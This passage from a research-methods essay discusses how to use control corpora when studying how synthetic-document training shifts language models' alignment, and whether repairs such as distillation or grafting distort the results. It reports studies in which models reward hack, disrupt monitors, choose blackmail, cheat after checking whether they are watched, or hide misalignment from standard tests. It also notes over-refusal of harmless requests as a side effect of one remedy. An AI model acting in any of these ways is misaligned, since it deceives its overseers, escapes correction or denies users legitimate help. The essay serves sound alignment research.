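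Now suppose that every target run had scored 3 points lower. The total change would be 8 points, with an interval of 4.2 to 11.8, while the control's change would still not be significant. Comparing the two groups directly would give a content effect of 4 points, with an interval of −1.9 to 9.9. The data therefore wouldn't establish a content effect, even though only the target corpus had a significant effect.

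To show that a side effect is negligible, the team would have to set a limit for "negligible" in advance and show that the whole interval lies within it. If the limit were 2 points in either direction, the team would need about 24 control runs just to make the interval narrow enough. Few teams can do that many runs. The others can still report the content effect with its interval, which already allows for the uncertainty in the control, without claiming that the side effect is zero.

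### How far scores vary between runs

The spread in the invented example is plausible. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on 14,624 instructions and answers from either Alpaca or Dolly. They repeated each run with five seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. These runs and a further experiment on answers that Llama had generated produced 150 checkpoints, which they tested on SORRY-Bench's harmful requests.

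Training on Alpaca or Dolly raised compliance substantially for both models, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, after four passes through Dolly, Llama complied with 73 to 82 per cent of the requests, depending on the seed. Part of that range comes from sampling, because the models generated text with some randomness (a temperature of 0.7). But scores also differed between seeds at a temperature of zero, where the same model always gives the same answer.

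Results also varied between repeated tests of the same model, generally more after fine-tuning than before. When asked to write something cruel about Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama rebuked the user in one sample and wrote the abuse in another. Temperature could also change a conclusion. Llama's average compliance was always higher at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, but the results from different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who tested only one model might have found the opposite.

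These models are small, and the paper describes them as instruction-tuned but links to their pretrained versions. Its results are therefore better evidence of how much scores vary than of how much safety a finished model loses. If a larger model's scores varied as much, a researcher who trained one copy on each of two corpora could see a nine-point gap even if both corpora had the same effect.

Fraser and colleagues also used a control to isolate the effect of the training process itself. They kept the questions, replaced the answers with ones Llama had written, and fine-tuned Llama on them. Compliance rose much less than with the original answers, and after one pass through the Dolly questions it fell. So the damage came mostly from unfamiliar text, and much less from LoRA or from compressing the weights to four bits. A control corpus of neutral documents written by the model under study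 would therefore probably do less damage than equally neutral documents by another model, and subtracting its effect would overstate the content's share.

### A jump on one test

Jose and Stastny's study of documents that present reward hacking as acceptable shows how much a missing control can matter. They scored Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on ten measures of misalignment and averaged the scores. Eight measures came from Petri, a tool in which one language model probes another for bad behaviour, and the other two were Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague. After document training, and before any reinforcement learning, the Monitor Disruption score had risen from about 0 to about 0.9, while the average of the other nine measures had risen only from 0.265 to 0.298.

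Monitor Disruption is one of ten equally weighted measures, so its jump alone adds about 0.09 to the overall average. The other nine together add about 0.03. Three-quarters of the total rise of roughly 0.12 therefore comes from one test, but a reader who saw only the average might think the model had become worse in general. Jose and Stastny aren't sure why the model scores so badly on this test, and they note that critics have called the scenario unrealistic.

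Both scores come from single models, so there is no way to tell whether the rise from 0.265 to 0.298 is larger than the variation between training runs. The jump on Monitor Disruption is too large for that to be much of a concern. It also recurred in separate training runs, in which the two researchers replaced more of the target documents with ordinary web text. The last two columns below are calculated from their totals:

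| Web text (% of documents) | All documents | Target documents | Target tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 112,908 | about 56,500 | about 200 million |
| 90 | 112,900 | about 11,300 | about 40 million |
| 99 | 149,899 | about 1,500 | about 5 million |

Overall misalignment rose slightly as the target documents became rarer. In all three mixes, most of the increase over the untouched model came from Monitor Disruption. Jose and Stastny conclude that too little dilution didn't cause the misalignment, and suspect that it comes with the belief itself.

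That may be right, but cutting the target documents nearly 38-fold should weaken an effect of their content, unless 1,500 documents were already enough. They may have been, because Slocum and colleagues implanted beliefs with about five million tokens. The misalignment could instead come from training on documents as such. That effect would be about the same in all three mixes, since each contained more than 110,000 documents, or perhaps slightly larger in the 99 per cent mix, which had a third more documents than the others.

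The study lacks a run on web text alone, which would separate these explanations. If the score on Monitor Disruption stayed near zero in that run, the target documents would be necessary for the effect, even if only a few were needed. If the score rose to 0.9 again, the belief would have played no part in the increase. The first outcome seems more likely, because general damage to the model's alignment should have affected more than one of the ten measures.

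A comparison with web text would still not show whether the message matters or only the subject. Jose and Stastny already have a model that could help answer this without new training. For another experiment, they trained the same Llama model on about 19,000 documents saying that AIs that reward hack also tend to be consequentialists, meaning they judge actions by their outcomes. These documents have the same subject and come from the same pipeline, but they don't present reward hacking as acceptable. They aren't neutral either, and there are fewer of them. Still, it would be good evidence for the belief explanation if this model scored near zero on Monitor Disruption before reinforcement learning.

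### What a low share of target documents can show

An earlier experiment at Anthropic seems to count against a general effect of document training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tried several synthetic corpora at several dilutions. According to Jose and Stastny, initial misalignment rose unless the corpus linked reward hacking with misalignment and made up only 1 per cent of the documents. If training on ordinary text were harmful in itself, a mix that was 99 per cent ordinary text should have done harm.

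But MacDiarmid and colleagues added their documents before post-training, when the model had no assistant training to lose. They also chose that mix partly because its initial misalignment was low. The lowest of several noisy scores is usually low partly by luck, so a repeat of the same run might look slightly worse.

An unchanged score may also mean that dilution has hidden the misalignment instead of preventing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chats, with at least three seeds for each mixture. On the standard questions, misalignment stayed below 0.4 per cent even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code. But a model trained on only 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time when they instructed it, in a system prompt, to format its answers as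 a Python string, as in the code examples.

In another experiment, a fifth of the training recipes were for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were harmless. After training on them, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Both experiments used chats, so the same may not happen with documents. Still, a researcher who finds no effect at 1 per cent should repeat the test with prompts that resemble the target documents.

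### Attributing what happens after later training

The main finding of Jose and Stastny concerns what happened when their models then learned to reward hack through reinforcement learning. These are the average scores without Monitor Disruption:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without document training | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| With document training | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

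The rise was four times as large in the document-trained model. An exact permutation test compared five models trained without the documents with four trained with them. There are 126 ways to divide nine models into groups of five and four. With Monitor Disruption included, no other division gave as large a gap as the real one, so the p-value was 1/126, or 0.008, the smallest the test can give. Without Monitor Disruption, the p-value was 0.016.

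With three runs in each group, there are only 20 ways to divide the six runs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1. With three seeds per corpus, this test therefore can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the effect.

The test counts each reinforcement learning run as one observation, which is better than pooling thousands of answers as if they were independent. But the document-trained runs all start from the same round of document training, so the p-value doesn't account for how results might vary if that round were repeated.

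Jose and Stastny think the documents strengthened the model's association between reward hacking and misalignment. Document training might instead have weakened the model's earlier alignment, so that learning to hack could misalign it further. In one control, they patched the coding environment so that hacking was impossible, and the same reinforcement learning raised the document-trained model's score only from 0.298 to 0.334. Most of the rise therefore depends on learning to hack, but this control can't show whether it also depends on what the documents said. Putting a model trained on neutral documents through the hackable environment would test that.

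The consequentialism experiment also lacks a neutral corpus, but the omission matters less there. Only the model that was trained on documents about consequentialist reward hackers and also learned to hack gave consequentialist reasons much more often. General damage from document training would be very unlikely to produce that specific change.

### Optimism about AI, or any further training?

Tennant, Timm and colleagues reported in *Reproduction, Extension & Mitigations* (2025) that optimistic text about AI could reverse emergent misalignment. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,752 medical questions with dangerous answers, after which it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. They then turned six essays, including Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, into questions about the future of AI with hopeful answers, and trained the model on those for four passes. Its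 misalignment fell back to about the original level. The team had expected this, on the theory that training a model on text about good AIs makes it behave like them.

A reader replied that fine-tuning on general text unrelated to AI might have had the same effect. The last round of training could have made the model forget the harmful medical training without teaching it anything about AI. The team had scores for the original, misaligned and realigned models, but had no model whose last round used different data, so it couldn't tell how much of the recovery was due to the optimism.

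Some of the team's own results support the reader. After the medical training, the model also got simple facts wrong, claiming that sharks are made of jelly and that Mickey Mouse wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. Training on optimism brought factual errors back to the original level too. Essays about the future of AI don't teach these facts, so the model was probably losing all the effects of the medical training. A supporter of the original theory could answer that hopeful text restored a helpful persona, which also gives correct facts, and only a control can show which explanation is right.

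*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides more direct evidence. The researchers made a model misaligned by training it on vulnerable code, then fine-tuned it on a small number of correct answers. This suppressed the misalignment whether the answers were about code or a different domain, so the training data evidently doesn't have to be optimistic about AI to have this effect.

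But unrelated data don't always help. The same paper reports that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and misaligned after only 5 to 10 steps of training on harmless human-written datasets. A control for the realignment experiment should therefore match the optimistic data as closely as possible. It should use the same number of machine-written questions and answers, on a subject such as gardening, and train for the same four passes. The general text that the reader had in mind would change the format as well as the subject. Because the original data were question-and-answer pairs, neither result would show whether plain documents can reverse misalignment.

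Such a comparison should also look for hidden misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless chats. Even after 10,000 chats, models could pass the standard tests and still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues from the code. Llama's misalignment might also be hidden rather than gone, since Tennant and colleagues tested its recovery on open-ended questions without medical cues. The standard questions wouldn't show whether optimistic answers remove misalignment that gardening answers only hide, or whether both hide it equally well.

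### Which comparisons support the midtraining results?

Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training. Researchers have used it to test whether documents about AI can improve a model's later alignment. In a March 2026 study, OpenAI compared a copy of a model trained on documents about AIs choosing well, a copy trained on documents about AIs choosing badly, and a copy trained on neither. None of the copies had safety training afterwards.

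On multiple-choice questions similar to the scenarios in the documents, the copy trained on documents about good choices scored best, followed by the copy not trained on documents, then the copy trained on documents about bad choices. A shared side effect can't explain the gap between the two document-trained copies, so the content of the documents affected the scores.

On the chat tests, however, both document-trained copies did at least as well as the third. To support its suggestion that the documents made alignment more salient, OpenAI would need two more copies: one trained on 340 million tokens of ordinary text, to test whether more text of any kind helps, and one trained on documents about AIs in similar situations that don't say what those AIs chose. On tests in which the models acted as agents, the three copies' averages didn't differ significantly, but with one training run of each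 kind, that is only weak evidence that the documents had no effect.

*Alignment Pretraining*, the source of these documents, helps answer the question of extra text. Its researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and measured how often each chose the misaligned one of two actions. They wrote synthetic documents about situations like those in the article questions, but none for the textbook questions.

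| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, article questions (%) | Misaligned choices, textbook questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45 | 40 |
| Most of it removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9 | 6 |

These scores were measured before post-training. After it, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on the ordinary amount of text about AI, much as in OpenAI's chat results. The synthetic documents made up only about 1 per cent of the training text, so the amount of text is an unlikely explanation. The researchers suggest that early training on examples of bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to remove in post-training.

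The textbook column has the same ambiguity as Hu and colleagues' opposed corpora. Documents about aligned AIs cut misaligned choices by 34 points, while documents about misaligned AIs left them unchanged. Two explanations fit these results. The model may have learned only from the good examples, or reading about AIs in difficult situations may lower misaligned choices by 17 points whatever the AIs do, while the documents' message lowers or raises them by another 17. Each model was also trained only once, because of the cost, and the paper's error bars cover only different wordings of the questions.

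In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-Tuning*, Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026) combined synthetic documents with chats based on a constitution, a statement of how the model should behave. According to Jose and Stastny, adding the documents did not improve alignment, and the models showed more misalignment in response to particular cues than models trained only on the chats. This is a good reason to doubt that the documents were useful, but it can't show whether their content caused the extra misalignment, because the chat-only models had no document training at all. Replacing the documents with the same amount of neutral text would separate the effect of their content from the effect of training on documents.

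Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) included a control of this kind in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They trained one copy of each pretrained model on documents about a fictional charter with seven rules for choosing ships' crews, and a control copy on the same number of tokens of unrelated text. Both copies then went through the same instruction training, followed by examples that demonstrated five of the seven rules.

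Both copies learned to follow the five demonstrated rules fully. Without the control, this result would have been credited to the charter documents, but the examples alone were enough. On the two rules that the examples left out, GLM-4.5-Air scored 53 per cent after the charter documents and 19 per cent after the unrelated text. Gemma 3 27B scored 37 and 26 per cent. The content effect was 34 points in GLM and 11 in Gemma. A researcher who assumed that a model would score zero on rules it had never seen would have overstated the effect by more than half in GLM and reported more than three times the actual effect in Gemma.

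The control run used only Dolmino, a general training mix, while half of the text in the charter run was synthetic documents generated for the experiment. The two sets of text may differ in style as well as subject. Style alone seems unlikely to teach a model two specific rules, so this difference probably matters little here, but it could matter much more for refusals or persona.

In another experiment, which came closer to training a finished model, Baines and colleagues trained the base version of Gemma-4-26B-A4B on documents and added the resulting weight change to the released instruction-tuned version. They reported a gain over the control of 34 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, but 8 per cent after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The charter run used 190 million tokens and the control run 50 million, so either figure may partly reflect the extra training.

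## Can the side effects be prevented without spoiling the comparison?

Several remedies reduce the damage from document training, but each also changes the model in other ways, which can change the score that the experiment is meant to explain.

Recall the invented example in which the untouched model complied with 5 per cent of harmful requests, the control copies with 9 per cent and the copies trained on documents about a scheming AI with 16 per cent. Suppose a remedy lowers the control copies to 6 per cent and the target copies to 10. If both groups get the remedy, the content effect is 4 points instead of 7. If only the target copies get it, the team compares 10 with 9 and finds almost no content effect. With $R$ marking runs that include the remedy,

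$$T_R - C = (T_R - C_R) + (C_R - C)$$

The last bracket is the remedy's effect on the control copies, here −3 points, which is unrelated to the scheming documents. The control copies must therefore get the same remedy as the target copies. Even then, the remedy may weaken the content effect itself, as it does here, and a control can't correct for that.

The simplest remedy is to mix ordinary web text or chats into the documents, but it is unreliable. Adding web text weakens both the offset in the activations and the learning of facts. In *Propensities Please*, adding chats did not prevent the loss of reasoning.

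### Distillation from the untouched model

What did prevent that loss was on-policy distillation. In ordinary distillation, a student model learns from text that a teacher model has written. In on-policy distillation the student writes the text, and the teacher supplies only the probabilities it would have given to each token. Here the student is the model in training and the teacher is the untouched model. After every second step of document training, the recipe inserts a distillation step:

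1. The model in training answers science questions from GPQA and writes out its reasoning.
2. The untouched model assigns probabilities to the tokens of those answers.
3. The difference between the two models' predictions is added to the training loss.

If the model in training gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the untouched model gives it $q_i$, the difference at one position is the reverse KL divergence:

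$$D = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose the untouched model begins its answer with a chain of thought 95 per cent of the time, and document training has cut this to 10 per cent. Counting only the choice between reasoning and answering at once, $D$ is about 2.4 nats, which pulls the model strongly back towards reasoning. If the two models agree, $D$ is zero and the step changes nothing, whereas fine-tuning on a fixed set of chats would still push the model towards the exact words of the examples.

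Distillation made up less than 1 per cent of the loss in the final runs, and its exact weight barely mattered. *Propensities Please* reports that this small share was enough to prevent the collapse, but gives no table of scores with and without distillation. The models still learned the documents, typically answering more than 80 per cent of open questions about the new facts correctly, up from zero.

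Commercial developers use the same technique to repair models after specialised training. *Pailitao-MMSearch* (2026) describes a shopping-search model whose developers couldn't mix in the original pretraining data because it was proprietary, so they distilled from the original model. The *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes sampling a recommendation model's answers with extra randomness, so that stray product tokens would turn up in ordinary text and the teacher could correct them. The same method should correct run-on answers, because the original model would give a low probability to any text that continues past the natural end.

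Distillation protects behaviour mainly on prompts like those it uses, because the loss covers only the answers to those prompts. It protects other behaviour only to the extent that the behaviour depends on the same weights. Distilling on science questions preserved reasoning in a sales conversation, perhaps because a model chooses whether to reason before every answer. But a model has no opportunity for blackmail when it answers a science question, and the reward-seeking model kept its original blackmail rate only when the distillation prompts resembled the blackmail scenario.

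Distillation can spoil an experiment. When the researchers distilled on the exact prompts of an evaluation, the model could still recall the implanted fact but stopped using it in that evaluation. This is expected, because distillation trains the model to answer those prompts as the untouched model would, whatever the documents say.

A milder version of this problem may have affected the reward-seeking model. The researchers wrote ten scenarios similar to their original test, distilled on eight of them, and tested on the remaining two and the original. The model hardly ever cited the implanted facts in its reasoning, possibly because the distillation prompts were so similar to the test. The researchers treat their results as lower bounds. That is reasonable for showing that a hidden tendency exists, but a lower bound can't show that documents have no effect.

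*Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) describes a variant that also teaches new material. The frozen original model gets a worked example in its prompt, and the model being trained learns to match the original's predictions without the example. This may disturb the model less than training on unfamiliar text, but it trains on answers instead of the documents, so it can't show what training on documents does.

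### Adding weight changes together

Another remedy is to train the base model on the documents and then add the changes that post-training made to the original base model's weights:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{base + documents}} + (\theta_{\text{finished}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

This takes almost no computing beyond the document training itself. The Samsung team behind *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* tried it on Llama 3 8B after training on a billion tokens of news:

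| Test (per cent correct) | Instruct, untouched | Instruct, trained on news | Base, trained on news, with post-training changes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, all instructions in a prompt followed | 35.3 | 22.6 | 37.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 39.7 | 35.5 | 40.3 |
| GSM8K, lenient marking | 75.1 | 68.0 | 73.2 |
| GSM8K, strict marking | 75.0 | 55.4 | 49.5 |
| Average of all tests | 62.9 | 58.0 | 63.1 |

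The strict GSM8K score is even lower than after training the Instruct model directly, although the average appears fully restored. The base model's strict score fell ten points after the news training, and adding the post-training changes apparently didn't reverse that damage. The method can only avoid harm that comes from overwriting post-training.

The method also works less well on small models. Adding one Llama generation's post-training changes to the other's base model raised the average score by more than ten points. Doing the same with two generations of Qwen at 1.5 billion parameters raised it by less than half a point. These tests don't cover refusals or persona.

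Nutter and colleagues do the same sum in a different order. They learn the document update on the base model, usually as a LoRA adapter, and add it to the finished model, which they call grafting. Because a stronger belief often comes with more damage, they also compared the methods at about the same strength of belief. They trained Qwen3-14B on five false claims and chose the earliest checkpoint of the directly trained model that believed the claims as strongly as the grafted one:

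| Model (scores out of 100) | Belief in the false claims | Capability and tool use | Separation of real from made-up entities | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| Trained directly | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

Grafting avoided most of the damage here with almost no loss of belief, but it worked less well for the hidden quirks from AuditBench. Grafted and directly trained models showed about equal belief in the documents' invented companies and products, but the grafted ones showed the quirks less. On a 100-point scale of quirk strength, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 27.2 untouched, 74.6 after direct training and 42.5 after grafting. Grafting kept only about a third of the rise, compared with about four-fifths for Qwen3-14B. A team that checked only whether the model had learned the facts would miss this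 loss.

With chat data, the effect can almost disappear after grafting. Qwen3-14B trained directly on bad medical advice had a misalignment rate of 15 per cent, but the grafted version's rate was 0.13 per cent. Tripling the size of the added weight change raised the rate to 15.8 per cent, so the graft did contain the misalignment. Nutter and colleagues have seen this mismatch only with chat data. Still, researchers who find no effect after grafting should repeat the test with a larger weight change, and enlarge the control's weight change by the same factor.

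The benefit of grafting depends on training the adapter on the documents before post-training begins. Nutter and colleagues trained adapters at several stages of OLMo-3-32B's development and added each to the final Instruct model, which scored 61.3 on decisiveness without an adapter. With the adapter trained before any instruction tuning, the score was 63.4. Adapters trained at later stages, including intermediate checkpoints, lowered it to between 31.9 and 44.2. Grafting therefore needs a released base model, so it can't be used on gpt-oss, which doesn't have one.

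### Repeating post-training

The most faithful remedy is to train the base model on the documents and then post-train it, as one team does with Nemotron 3 120B. The control model should be trained on ordinary text instead, then given the same post-training.

Nutter and colleagues tested the approach on Qwen3-14B-Base with AuditBench's animal-welfare documents. For the control, they replaced every synthetic document with ordinary web text of the same length. They then trained both versions on 200,000 examples of chat, science and software engineering. They made two more models from the finished control, training one directly on the documents and giving the other a graft.

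| Model | Strength of the quirk (0–100) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 29 | 82 |
| Documents before post-training | 46 | 92 |
| Documents after post-training | 66 | 3 |
| Grafted | 72 | 65 |

Putting the documents first avoided the collapse in mathematics and left the model's belief in made-up entities only 5 points higher than the control's. But the content effect was also smaller, at 17 points compared with 37 when the documents came last.

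Nutter and colleagues used an unusual graft in this experiment. They took the weights of the base model trained on the documents, subtracted those of the base model trained on ordinary text, and added only the difference. This applies the idea of subtracting a control score to the weights themselves. The grafted model still scored 17 points below the control on GSM8K, so subtracting weights doesn't guarantee that the side effects cancel.

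Outside groups can run a modest version of post-training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes post-training every model family on the same 200,000 conversations (about 257 million tokens). That recipe removes the written reasoning from the conversations, so it would be a poor choice for studying whether documents damage reasoning. It is also much smaller than a developer's own post-training and includes no reinforcement learning.

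*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) applies the same principle on a larger scale. To measure the effect of 65.4 billion tokens of midtraining for software agents, NVIDIA gave the models with and without it the same fine-tuning on about 33 billion tokens. That is a fair way to decide whether the midtraining is worthwhile. But the model without midtraining wasn't trained on other text instead, so part of any gain could come from the extra training alone, as in OpenAI's midtraining study.

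*Alignment Pretraining* gives two reasons for inserting documents early. The first is that later fine-tuning often damages capabilities, so developers may want to reserve the last stage of training for improving them. The second is that a model that starts post-training with good dispositions may be less likely to develop a misaligned persona that pretends to be aligned. Only an experiment that repeats post-training can test the second reason, because a graft adds the documents' effect after post-training has finished.

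Later training can also erase what a model learned from the documents. Baines and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of midtraining text about their fictional charter, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13 per cent, though the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. Those examples contradicted the documents, so ordinary post-training may be less destructive. But a model's stated beliefs aren't enough to show that those beliefs still guide its actions.

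The choice of remedy can therefore determine the result. Nutter and colleagues tested versions of Nemotron Super 120B that another team had midtrained on ordinary text, either alone or mixed with documents about an AI constitution. After supervised fine-tuning, the version with the constitution documents chose blackmail in 31.5 per cent of runs and the control in 37 per cent, a content effect of 5.5 points. When they instead grafted the documents' effect onto the fine-tuned control, the rate was 1.2 per cent, a content effect of almost 36 points. The smaller figure is the better estimate of what a developer would gain by adding the documents before post-training, since the larger one shows the effect the documents can have when no later training weakens it.

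### Protecting refusals

Research on continual learning, which studies how a network can learn new tasks without losing old ones, offers more targeted remedies. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested several of them. They first gave Llama-2-7B safety training with 5,000 harmful requests and refusals, plus 5,000 harmless requests that merely looked harmful. Then they fine-tuned it on 5,000 GSM8K problems:

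| Method | What it does during fine-tuning | Attack success rate (%) | GSM8K problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing extra | 66.0 | 24.8 |
| Dark Experience Replay (DER) | Replays stored safety examples and matches the safe model's logits on them | 0.5 | 22.0 |
| A-GEM | Removes the part of an update that would raise the loss on stored safety examples | 0.9 | 22.6 |
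| Learning without Forgetting | Keeps the final layer's activity on the new data close to the safe model's | 2.7 | 20.4 |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | Penalises changes to the weights that matter most for safety | 44.8 | 23.8 |

DER adds a second term to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new data}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2\big]$$

Here $x$ is a stored safety example, $f_\theta(x)$ is the current model's logits, and $z$ is the logits that the safe model gave before fine-tuning. The method needed only 250 stored examples. It resembles distillation from the untouched model, except that the text is fixed in advance instead of being generated by the model being trained.

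A model protected this way may also become too cautious. When a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the DER model refused 14.4 per cent of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 1.3 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.0 per cent with Learning without Forgetting.

These experiments used task data, and the methods may behave differently with plain documents. Learning without Forgetting seems a particularly bad fit, because the final layer's activity determines the logits, and keeping it unchanged on the target documents would directly oppose learning their content. DER and A-GEM should interfere less, because their constraints apply to separate safety examples. But both train the model to keep refusing, so an experiment that uses either can't measure how documents affect refusals. They are better suited to studying some other trait, when lost refusals would be a nuisance.

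### Repairing the damage or subtracting it

The alternative is to leave the damage in both copies and subtract it, as Apollo does when it leaves out its fixes for gibberish. This keeps the documents' full effect and adds no second treatment. It works well when the side effect shifts a score by a similar amount in both copies, as a modest loss of refusals might.

Subtracting the control copy's rate from the target copy's doesn't work when the damage from training prevents the behaviour from appearing. Suppose the documents would make a model cheat in 30 per cent of cases, but only after reasoning about whether anyone was watching. If training on documents has destroyed its ability to reason, the target and control copies may both cheat in 2 per cent of cases. The difference is then zero, and even a perfect control corpus can't recover the effect. Incoherent answers cause the same problem for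 comparisons of misalignment rates.

If the budget allows, a team can train models on both corpora with and without the remedy and compare $T_R - C_R$ with $T - C$. With five seeds for each, that takes 20 runs. If the two differences agree, the remedy probably hasn't distorted the content effect. If $T_R - C_R$ is smaller, the remedy may have suppressed the content, or the damage may have exaggerated the content effect in $T - C$. To help tell which happened, the team can test whether the repaired model still acts on its new beliefs in situations unlike the distillation prompts.

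A team with only one pair of corpora should first train a control copy without any remedy. If the control's answers end properly, stay coherent and contain about as much reasoning as the untouched model's, the team can train the target copy the same way and subtract the side effects measured in the control. If not, the team should choose a remedy using the control corpus alone, before seeing any target results, and then apply it unchanged to both copies.
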